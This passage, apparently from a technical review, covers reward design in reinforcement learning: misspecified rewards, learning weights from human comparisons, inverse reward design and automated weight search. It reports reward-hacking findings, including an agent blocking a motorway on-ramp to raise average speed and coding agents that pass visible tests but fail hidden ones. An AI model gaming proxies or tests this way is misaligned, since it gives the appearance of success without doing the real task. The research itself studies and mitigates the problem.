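A later study suggests that the difficulty depends on the task. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to write either goals or rewards that would make a simulated robot or car behave as it did in a video. In the main study of 15 people, 47% of the rewards were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. In two follow-up studies that changed the videos or the task, about two-thirds of the rewards were correct, and a similar share of the goals were. But nothing in these tasks happened by chance and the agents couldn't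 get stuck in loops, so participants didn't face the problem that the experts had in Hungry Thirsty.

### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Trial and error can only correct flaws that the designer notices, and a weak agent may not reveal them. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each one, mainly varying the size of the neural network, and scored the agents on the true reward.

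| Kind of error | Traffic example | Flawed rewards under which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights: the right terms with the wrong relative importance | Penalizing lane changes too little | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept: a different measurement in place of the right one | Average speed instead of journey time | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope: the right measurement over too small an area or period | Speed near the junction only | 1 of 1 |

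In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. One was a real version of Wu's blocked on-ramp. The agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway and earned reward for average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that motorway traffic never had to slow down. A designer who tuned this reward with a small network would not have seen this problem.

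Nine cases are too few to establish which kind of error is worst. The cases where a wrong weight was harmless fit the earlier finding that a weight can often vary widely before the best policy changes. But in one of them, the Atari game, larger networks caused no problem, while longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Checking that the two rewards rise together doesn't rule this out. In most of Pan and colleagues' simulations, the flawed and true rewards were still positively correlated after training, even when the agent was exploiting the difference. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where high reward goes with real quality early in training but later stops doing so.

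More recent work shows that greater ability doesn't always make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though none closed it. The gap also grew with program size, from a maximum of 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code to a maximum of 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

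The two results differ partly because Pan and colleagues trained agents on the flawed reward, while Zhao and colleagues tested existing models as they revised their code. Another likely reason is that a good program passes both sets of tests, so a more skilled model can get full marks without cheating. In the traffic simulation, blocking the ramp earns more reward than any policy that does the task as intended, so a more skilled agent is more likely to block the ramp.

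A small weight doesn't make a flawed term safe either. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a language model to search for medical information, with a reward for correct answers and a much smaller one for correct formatting. The formatting score kept rising while correctness fluctuated without improving. When formatting earned a reward only in correct answers, both scores rose.

### When is trial and error reasonable?

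Trial and error is a sensible way to help an agent learn if the designer keeps the definition of the task fixed. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can tune the second freely, retune it for each new algorithm, and judge every agent by the first. Shi and Knox's procedure similarly allows a designer to add shaping terms if the chosen reward terms give too weak a signal.

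A designer can also learn what the task requires by watching agents. Suppose the delivery robot learns to wait outside the lift, where it blocks hospital beds. Nobody had thought to list this problem, and the designer should add a penalty for it to the task reward. In the Hungry Thirsty study, half of the experts pointed to a specific error at least once before changing their reward. One realized that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also punish the agent for walking back to the water.

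The designer can tell the two kinds of change apart by asking whether a perfect learner would still need the change. Without the new penalty, even a perfect learner would block the lift, so the penalty belongs in the task reward. A perfect learner wouldn't need the reduced crash penalty that keeps a beginner driving, so that change belongs only in the version of the reward used for training.

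## Can weights be learned from people's comparisons of behaviour?

Most people find it easier to say which of two trips went better than to say how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision. A designer can therefore show people pairs of trajectories, ask which trajectory in each pair they prefer, and work out which weights fit the answers.

### Each answer rules out some weights

Suppose a commuter can take the bus or pay 5 dollars more for a train that saves 10 minutes. The reward subtracts d points for each dollar and m points for each minute. If the commuter takes the train, 10m must be at least 5d, so they value a minute at 50 cents or more. If they wouldn't pay 10 dollars for the same saving, they value a minute at no more than a dollar. Asking next whether they would pay 7.50 dollars would halve the remaining range, whatever they answered.

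The same reasoning works with any number of terms. Preferring trajectory A to trajectory B means that

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ) > 0

where a and b are the two trajectories' totals for each term. Think of each possible set of weights as a point in a space with one axis per weight. The points that rate A and B equally form a flat surface through the origin, and the answer rules out everything on one side of it. After several answers, the remaining weights form a wedge with its tip at the origin. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never leaves the wedge, so the answers can fix only the ratios between weights.

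### Choosing the next question

Random questions waste people's time because earlier answers have often settled them already. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a program construct each pair of driving trajectories to rule out as much of the remaining space of weights as possible. Since the person's answer can't be known in advance, the program makes the smaller of the two possible reductions as large as it can, as *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains. This method learned the right reward faster than choosing questions without regard to earlier answers.

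*APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, notes that the rule often produces pairs of very similar trajectories. If the program treats answers as partly random, it predicts a 50:50 choice between two identical trajectories under every set of weights. Either answer then appears to remove half the space, although it reveals nothing about the weights. Later methods choose the question whose answer should be most informative about them. In tests described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), such questions received fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

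After selecting the reward terms, Shi and Knox use a cutting-plane method as the last step to find the weights. They start with a box containing all the weights they consider possible and choose a flat surface through a central point of the box. They then construct two trajectories that have equal total reward for any weights on that surface, ask which is better, discard the weights on the side that contradicts the answer, and repeat with the rest. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, n is the number of weights, R is the size of the box and ε is the acceptable error. For the delivery robot's three weights, with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log κ is about 17, and reducing ε to 0.001 adds about 7. The actual number of questions also depends on a constant that the formula leaves out.

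This bound assumes that people never answer wrongly, and Shi and Knox report no experiments. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) also disputes that cutting planes guarantee accurate weights after a fixed number of questions. The disagreement probably arises because Shi and Knox's bound rests on how much volume each cut removes, but a region of possible weights with very little volume can still be long and thin, which leaves some ratio between weights uncertain. Zilberstein and colleagues found that the method can stall in this way when they asked for high accuracy. They therefore ask at most 30 cutting-plane questions, then switch to a second method that has a guaranteed limit.

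They tried the combination on 26 people, who compared outcomes of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each outcome listed six totals for the whole system, such as the life years gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. Each person needed between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. The fitted weights then predicted an average of 75.8% of each person's answers to ten new questions. That rose to 91.2% when the researchers forgave mistakes on close calls.

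On average, people gave life years 37% of the total weight and waiting-list survival 28%, though individuals differed widely. A policy trained on the averaged weights achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US rules. But giving each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain achieved 92%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on getting the six weights right.

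The participants judged hypothetical outcomes, which gives some support to asking people about invented trajectories. It is less clear whether people can judge ones that could never happen. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, make the task easier by comparing trajectories that differ in at most two terms. They fitted weights to 1,000 or 2,000 simulated answers, far more than most people would give, and have not yet tested the method on people.

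### Allowing for inconsistent answers

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for learning rewards from preferences, treats every answer as partly random. If G is a trajectory's return under the current weights, then

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

Equal returns give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%.

An algorithm fits the weights by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −log(probability) over all the answers, which makes the actual answers as probable as possible. Suppose the commuter's reward subtracts 1 point per dollar and 0.6 points per minute. The train then scores 10 × 0.6 − 5 = 1 point more than the bus, so choosing the train adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss and choosing the bus adds 1.31. Each answer changes the weights to favour the trajectory that the person preferred, and the change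 is larger when the answer was less probable under the current weights.

If both weights triple, a minute is still worth 60 cents, but the train's lead grows to 3 points and the predicted probability that the commuter takes it rises to 95%. The overall size of the fitted weights therefore reflects how consistent the answers are and doesn't measure how much the person cares. This is harmless if the designer fits all the weights together, but it can be misleading if they fit some and set others by hand.

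Weights can also be learned from demonstrations. If an expert's trips average 20 minutes and 6 dollars, any policy with the same averages earns the same expected return as the expert under every set of weights on those two terms. Many methods therefore adjust the weights until the best policy under them has the same averages as the expert. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combine demonstrations with comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, because good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics and each comparison carries little information.

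### Scoring weights against a set of preferences

A designer who prefers to choose weights by hand can still use comparisons to check them. The score that some practitioners saw in the Lunar Lander study is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When some pairs tie, its formula is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of agreements and Q is the number of disagreements. X counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y counts pairs that tie only for the person. With 10 agreements, 3 disagreements and 2 pairs that tie only under the reward, the score is 7/√(15 × 13), or 0.50.

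*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score with a driving example. A successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Everybody would rank these outcomes in that order. But a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, and most people wouldn't. The reward matches people's ranking on five of the six pairs among these four options and scores 0.67. As with the indifference point, the problem shows up only in a comparison that includes a gamble.

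In Muslimani and colleagues' later Lunar Lander study, practitioners who saw the score reported a 30% lower workload than those who didn't, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group. Practitioners can tell from the score that a set of weights is wrong, but not which weight to change.

The landing rates of 63% and 20% also depend heavily on individuals. In the group without the score, one participant's agents landed on the pad 99% of the time and the other four participants' agents never did. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a better agent. Two participants chose the same weights for the terms that looked most important, but the one whose agents never landed had a score of 0.68, while the one whose agents always landed had 0.62.

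### Learning the weights directly

An algorithm can't easily maximize the score itself, because a small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order and so provides no direction for improvement. Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, which is the average over all comparisons of

y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if they preferred B, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, each comparison's contribution approaches 1 or −1 as α grows, and the average approaches the original score. Training minimizes 1 minus this average.

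The main difference from cross-entropy is that Soft-TAC largely ignores answers that strongly contradict the current weights. If the weights favour the wrong trajectory by 3 points, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that difference is 95% of its maximum, while the gradient of Soft-TAC with α = 1 is about 1% of its maximum.

Muslimani and colleagues fitted Lunar Lander's eight weights to 148 comparisons by one expert, ten times with each loss. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC weights landed on the pad in 70% of tests, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained on the game's well-tuned standard reward landed on it in every test. Fitting the weights worked about as well as tuning by the practitioners who had the score, without the 44 rounds of adjustment.

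In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, only the weight for progress along the track was fitted at first, and the others stayed at their usual values. The data were 1,429 pairs of laps, and the faster lap in each pair always counted as the better one.

| Source of the weight | Weight on progress | Alignment score | Average best lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 0.97 | 270.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 |
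| Standard reward | 1.0 | – | 276.0 |

Soft-TAC clearly produced faster drivers, but its progress weight of 7 and cross-entropy's 0.5 have nearly the same alignment score, so the comparisons give little reason to prefer one to the other. The weights differ because of the pairs that each loss can't fit. Those pairs kept the weight small under cross-entropy but had no effect under Soft-TAC, so the weight grew, and a larger progress weight happened to suit this task.

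The researchers also fitted weights for overtaking and collisions to 118 comparisons, to produce an aggressive driver and a timid one. The aggressive Soft-TAC reward had an overtaking weight of about 2.8 and almost no collision penalty. The timid one had no overtaking weight and a collision penalty of at least 2.2. The aggressive agent averaged 24 collisions and the timid agent averaged 1. Part of this difference arose because the researchers tested the saved policies that best showed the intended style. With the standard reward, this selection alone changed the average from 4.4 collisions to 9.3, a much smaller difference than the one between the aggressive and timid agents.

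The timid rewards had an alignment score of about −0.27, so they contradicted more of the comparisons than they matched. This is probably because the researchers allowed only weights between 0 and 15. If the timid comparisons were the aggressive ones reversed, a negative overtaking weight would have scored about 0.77. The agents still drove timidly, but a designer who saw only the score would have rejected their reward.

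### Different weights can fit the same preferences

The ten Soft-TAC fits for Lunar Lander used the same comparisons and the same terms but produced very different weights. Here are the weights from three of the fits and from the standard reward, rescaled so that a crash always subtracts 100.

| Term | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from pad | −19 | −39 | −39 | −100 |
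| Speed | 0.5 | −12 | −13 | −100 |
| Tilt | −55 | 0.5 | −14 | −100 |
| Leg contact | 15 | 26 | −3 | 10 |
| Side engine | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.03 |
| Main engine | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Crash | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Safe landing | 302 | 148 | 218 | 100 |
| Alignment score | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Fit 1 penalizes tilt heavily, while fit 2 slightly rewards it. Fit 3 penalizes the legs for touching the ground. Yet the best and worst of these scores differ by only about three comparisons out of 148.

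The form of the terms explains some of this freedom. The first four measure changes from one step to the next, so apart from discounting, their totals depend only on how the craft starts and ends. Two runs that both finish upright and motionless on the pad have nearly the same totals for all four terms, however they got there, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about those weights.

These terms can still matter a great deal while an agent is learning to land, because they act as hints. Preferences over finished trajectories can't show how well a reward guides learning, and the 2025 paper proves that the alignment score is unaffected by potential-based hints if the trajectories in each pair start in the same way. That may be why the standard reward has the lowest score in the table but the best landing rate.

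The cross-entropy results show that sets of weights with similar scores can produce agents that behave very differently. All ten fits scored between 0.80 and 0.85. Their landing rates averaged 50%, with a standard error of 0.1667, the largest possible for ten rates with that average, so five of the agents must have landed on the pad almost every time and the other five almost never. Each set of weights trained only one agent, so luck in training may account for some of the split.

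A learned weight is therefore poor evidence of what a person values. The positive tilt weight in fit 2 doesn't mean the expert likes a tilted spacecraft. It is safer to ask which trade-offs hold under all the weights that fit the answers. The commuter who values a minute at between 50 cents and a dollar would certainly pay 3 dollars to save 10 minutes, but might or might not pay 7. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues check this with linear programming, which efficiently finds the largest and smallest values of a weighted sum under a set of constraints. If the same trajectory comes out better at both values, the answers already determine which one the person prefers. If not, the pair is a good candidate for the next query.

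### Wrong answers and missing terms

One wrong answer can permanently distort the estimate if a method treats every answer as certain. Suppose the commuter values a minute at 60 cents but carelessly turns down the 5-dollar train. The method then rules out values of 50 cents or more, and no later question tests them. Later answers push the estimate up towards 50 cents but can't push it past that. Shi and Knox see it as an advantage that their questions never produce conflicting answers, but without a conflict the designer has no sign of the mistake.

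Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove that a single false answer permanently excludes the true weights. To prevent this, they ask questions in batches and assume a maximum number of false answers in each. If a batch of ten may contain two false answers, they keep any weights that match at least eight of the answers. Each batch then rules out fewer weights, so the designer needs more answers.

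Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong answers don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof also requires that some available reward fits all the correct answers and that α is infinitely large, but their experiments used α = 1. They illustrate the benefit with five items worth 0 to 4 points, four correct comparisons and one wrong one. Soft-TAC raised the single weight to about 2.3, while the cross-entropy loss is lowest at about 0.5. However, both weights rank the five items correctly, as any positive weight would. Wrong answers are more serious when there are several weights, because they can also distort the ratios between them.

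Missing terms cause errors that more answers won't fix. Suppose the commuter values a minute at only 30 cents but takes the train because it has empty seats. If the reward has no term for seats, the fitted value of a minute will be at least 50 cents. As long as the faster option is also the more comfortable one, every new answer will support this wrong estimate. Describing trajectories only by their totals stops seats from influencing the answers, but it also prevents the designer from learning that seats matter.

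If no weights can fit all of a person's answers, the reward function may be missing a term. Even the best Lunar Lander fit disagreed with the expert on about nine of the 148 comparisons. Scattered disagreements may be mistakes, but if they have something in common, such as the person repeatedly choosing a slower and more expensive trip, the designer should look for a missing term before collecting more answers.

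## Can a hand-picked reward be treated as evidence instead of a command?

An answer to a preference query rules out some weights and leaves others possible. A designer's hand-picked weights give the same kind of information. The designer usually tries them in a few training settings and stops when the agent behaves well, which shows that the weights are good enough for those settings. Many other weights would have produced the same behaviour there but different behaviour elsewhere.

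*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a method. It starts from the weights the designer wrote, called the proxy, and infers a probability for each possible set of true weights, which would express what the designer wants in every setting.

### From written weights to probable ones

Inverse reward design, or IRD, assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true weights w:

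probability of writing proxy p ∝ exp(β × G(p, w))

Here G(p, w) is the expected return, under the true weights w, of the behaviour that the proxy p produces in the training setting. β describes how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer writes proxies at random, and at a very large β the designer almost always writes one of the best.

To turn these scores into probabilities, IRD divides by their sum over every proxy the designer could have written. This sum is the normalising constant, Z(w). Bayes' rule then gives

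probability of w, given p ∝ prior probability of w × exp(β × G(p, w)) / Z(w)

The delivery robot can take the side corridor or the main hall, and the corridor is better if a collision is worth more than 60 seconds. Suppose the designer had two options for the collision penalty, 20, which sends the robot through the hall, and 100, which sends it down the corridor, and chose 100. Let β be 0.1, and suppose three values of the true penalty seemed equally likely beforehand.

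| True penalty | Score for writing 100 | Score for writing 20 | Chance of writing 100 | Probability of this true penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.4 | 134.3 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 100 | 33.1 | 12.2 | 0.73 | 37% |
| 200 | 20.1 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 49% |

The most probable true penalty is 200, although the designer wrote 100. IRD infers the penalty only from the route that the proxy leads to, and a higher penalty makes the corridor more clearly the right choice.

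The table also shows why the normalising constant is necessary. Without it, 20 would look most probable, with a score of 49.4, only because a low penalty raises the return of every trip.

The constant is hard to compute because we have to work out how an agent would behave under each proxy in the sum. With five weights and ten possible values for each, there are 100,000 proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy's behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, then infers the weights from those demonstrations.

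### Terrain that was missing from training

The paper's main example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt and grass and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while staying off the grass, but after training the robot encounters lava.

No training trajectory contained lava, so every trajectory's total for lava was zero, and changing the lava weight doesn't change any of the training returns. The proxy therefore provides no evidence about that weight. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, each possible value is as probable after the inference as before.

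Suppose reaching the target earns 15 points and each step loses 1. The direct route takes six steps and crosses two lava cells, while the detour takes ten steps. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10.

| Choice | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −11 | 9 | 29 | 9 | −11 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
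| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes the average return drives through the lava, as it would if it took a lava weight of zero literally, but one that maximizes the worst-case return takes the detour.

In simulations, agents that combined IRD with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava when they had a separate indicator for each terrain. They also avoided a form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in the test, one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Training couldn't show which sensor's readings mattered, so the cautious agents went to the target that both sensors identified.

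In a harder version, each cell appeared only as 50 numbers, with no indicator for lava. IRD still worked about as well when the reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target and the reward depended on those labels. The training behaviour then no longer came from a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, but IRD still modelled it as if it did. The researchers generated all the proxies themselves, so these experiments don't show how well the method works on rewards that people write.

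### Caution depends on how the agent plans

An agent that plans with the average value of an uncertain weight acts as if it were sure of that value. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent learns from a demonstration instead of a written reward. One tile on its shortest route has an unknown reward. Crossing the tile has an average return of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around, so an agent that uses averages crosses. When the researchers scored the tile at two standard deviations below its average reward, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went around.

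Worst-case planning has a problem that averaging avoids: the chosen plan can depend on the baseline used to measure returns. Suppose two sets of weights are possible. Route A returns 3 under the first and 10 under the second, while route B returns 4 and 2. A has the better worst case, 3 against 2. But if the agent measures each return relative to B's under the same weights, A scores −1 and 8 and B scores 0 and 0, so B has the better worst case.

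The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. If it is the robot's starting position, staying put scores zero under every set of weights, so the robot moves only if some route scores above zero in the worst case. If the detour around the lava closes, the robot never moves, even though the direct route scores 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results using the average totals from training as the reference point, which leads an uncertain agent to look for a trip like the ones it made in training. They suspect this worked because their test maps resembled the training maps.

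The agent can also take the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole trip. This is more pessimistic, since it can combine the worst weight for one terrain from one set of weights with the worst weight for another terrain from a different set. It still worked better in the tests. The agent had only a limited sample of possible weights, and a single set in that sample might not include the worst value for every terrain.

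A cautious agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the new terrain were worth +10 a cell, the robot would give up 24 points by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be the better response to this kind of uncertainty.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for asking the designer questions about the intended reward. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys flights. She penalizes price, sees the program choose a 6-dollar flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. The program then picks the 7-dollar nonstop flight she wants, and she stops there, forgetting that she also dislikes overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't recover this preference from the final reward, because the best flight in the training set wasn't an overnight one.

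The remedy is to have Alice choose between two deliberately imperfect rewards, one that leads the agent to buy an 8-dollar daytime flight and one that leads it to buy a 6-dollar overnight flight. If she chooses the first and the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding an overnight flight is worth at least 2 dollars to her. In tests with simulated designers, after as few as five questions, choices from small sets like this led to better decisions in new settings than choices from the full set of rewards. But such questions can help determine the weight for a feature, such as overnight flights or lava, only if the training setting contains that feature.

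### Writing a separate reward for each setting

If a reward is only evidence about one setting, a designer doesn't need to find a single reward that works everywhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write one reward for each training setting, and the method multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards to infer a common reward.

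The separate rewards can look contradictory and still be consistent. Suppose the designer writes a collision penalty of 100 in the building with the side corridor, and the robot takes the corridor. In another building, where the safe and fast routes tie at a penalty of 200, the designer writes 20, and the robot takes the fast route. The first route suggests that the true penalty is above 60, and the second suggests that it is below 200. Any penalty between those limits works in both buildings. The average of the two written penalties is exactly 60, so it isn't inside that range.

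Ratner and colleagues compared this method with writing one reward for all the settings. In one study, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new settings, where regret is the gap between the return achieved and the best possible return.

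Part of this improvement could have come from the inference rather than from dividing the work, so the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the single rewards. This lowered regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better.

In further grid studies, the average gains were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains in a map, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as one shared by all the maps. The time saved was significant only with five maps, not with three, seven or nine.

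All of these studies showed participants the trajectory they were supposed to produce. Real designers have to decide what good behaviour looks like, and may overlook something when they do. The results show that people can match a known behaviour faster when they work on one setting at a time, but not that this helps them design better rewards for their own goals.

### Choosing settings that expose mistakes

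A designer with thousands of possible test settings can't write a reward for each. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a program to propose which setting the designer should write a reward for next. The program keeps a sample of the weights that fit the rewards written so far, then looks for the setting where a new reward should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Testing on an empty road reveals nothing if every plausible set of weights produces the same driving there, so a road where some sets lead to overtaking and others to braking is more useful.

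They tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane, using a reward with six terms. With simulated designers, the proposed settings led to lower regret than random settings or those with the densest traffic. Some of the most useful settings looked easy, including a nearly empty road where the current reward led to a crash.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the program chose the settings. The program also found roads that a search for violations alone would have missed, where the car narrowly avoided an obstacle without breaking any of the seven rules used to count violations.

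This approach can uncover a missing term as well as a wrong weight. If a designer notices that a term is missing and adds it, the program recalculates its estimates from all the earlier rewards with the new term included. But the program can propose a setting with lava only if the simulator contains lava. He and Dragan note that the method works best when the development settings include everything the robot could meet later.

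### Do the assumptions hold?

IRD needs its set of possible rewards to include something close to the true one. Mindermann and colleagues tested a case where it didn't by giving simulated designers preferences that depended on combinations of terms. A program that assumed a plain weighted sum ended up with little uncertainty about the weights but made poor decisions in new settings. Worst-case planning gives little protection here, because every reward the agent considers may be wrong in the same way.

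IRD also needs an accurate record of the settings the designer had in mind. Suppose that record wrongly includes a training map with lava. The proxy has no lava penalty, so an agent following it would drive through the lava, and IRD would infer that the designer doesn't mind lava. Designers can also be wrong about the setting. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) addresses rewards written under mistaken expectations, but it requires knowledge of the designer's own model of the task.

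The estimate of the designer's reliability also matters. In the corridor example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the probability that the true penalty is 20 from 14% to about 0.002%. When Bajgar and colleagues gave their method wrong values of β for demonstrations, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. Multiplying evidence from several rewards increases the risk of overconfidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes falling back on a wider range of possible rewards when two sources conflict, although this means learning less from each.

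The most doubtful assumption in inverse reward design (IRD) is that the proxy reward works in training. This assumption fits the experts whose rewards worked only in easy layouts, as long as they had those layouts in mind. But some rewards fail in the setting they were written for. If the proxy reward leads a traffic controller to block the on-ramp during training, IRD treats the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wants.

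Very little work from 2025 and 2026 tests IRD directly, though several papers also start from the idea that a written reward may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning updates where the reward is likely to be mistaken. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown, but assumes that the proxy doesn't otherwise depend on the environment, whereas IRD relies on the proxy's link to the training environment.

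Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ran the closest recent test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They point out that IRD's assumption of near-optimal behaviour fails in all four of their test environments, including the blocked on-ramp, though they didn't run IRD itself. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a correction learned from preferences. Each query compares a run by an agent trained on the current reward with a run by a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Training discourages any correction where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, training favours lowering the reward for the worse run over raising it for the better one.

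With simulated preferences and three runs per method, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative in final performance, and generally needed fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. So even a reward that produces bad behaviour can contain useful information about what the designer wants. In the blood sugar task, however, performance eventually got worse when the researchers trained agents on the repaired reward for longer.

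## Can weights be learned from the agent's results on the task?

Comparing trajectories and writing a reward for each setting both take a person's time. A designer who has a task metric can have a program tune the weights instead. The program picks weights, trains an agent with them, scores the agent on the metric, and uses the score to pick better weights.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, describe this as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a learning algorithm maximizes the weighted reward. In the outer loop, a second algorithm changes the weights to raise the metric. If A(w) is the policy that the learner produces from weights w, and M is the metric, the outer loop looks for

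w* = the w that maximises M(A(w))

Singh and colleagues' search for the optimal reward function in the food-and-water grid has this form, with fitness as the metric.

The agent never trains on M, so M can be a single score for a whole trajectory and doesn't have to be a sum over time steps. The method has two loops because a metric such as "delivered undamaged within two minutes" is easy to write down but too sparse for most agents to learn from.

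### Training many agents

The simplest outer loop tries every combination of weights. Lunar Lander's eight weights have seven free ratios, so trying ten values for each ratio would take 10 million training runs. Black-box search methods try far fewer combinations. They use only the weights and the resulting scores, so they work with any learner.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) used Bayesian optimisation to search over the weights of existing reward terms for four simulated movement tasks. The program fits a statistical model that predicts the metric from the weights and estimates each prediction's uncertainty. It then tries weights where the predicted metric is high or very uncertain. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents on 100 machines, so it took about ten times as long as training one agent but used up to 1,000 times as much computing.

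They compared this with using the same budget to tune the learner's settings, such as its learning rate, while keeping the standard weights. With SAC, a popular learning algorithm, searching the weights worked better on all four tasks. On the hardest, in which a humanoid has to travel as far as possible, it went almost six times as far, an improvement of 489%. With PPO, searching the weights worked better on only two of the four tasks.

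In earlier work, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2019) taught robots to navigate in two stages. They first searched for the reward weights that led the robots to reach the most goals, then kept those weights and searched for the best neural network size. The sparse metric caused little trouble because some goals were nearby and easy to reach, so scores differed even among weak agents.

Stopping bad runs early reduces the computation a search needs. Dierkes and colleagues trained many candidates for a ninth of the usual number of steps, trained the promising ones for a third, and trained only the best of those in full. They generated new candidates by differential evolution, which adds the difference between two existing sets of weights to a third set. The total computation equalled 133 full training runs with PPO and 80 with SAC. The search took 120 hours for a robot arm wiping a table, a task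 with seven reward weights.

They searched the weights and the learner's settings together, because the best value of one often depends on the other. To show this in Lunar Lander, they paired a reward weight with a learning setting, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten agents on every combination, for a total of 100,000 agents per pair. The joint search significantly beat published baselines in half of their environments and was competitive in the rest.

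A search over many agents also tends to pick lucky ones. If 1,000 agents are equally good but their scores vary by chance, the highest score will still look impressive. Dierkes and colleagues guarded against this by training ten new agents with the winning settings and reporting the new agents' scores.

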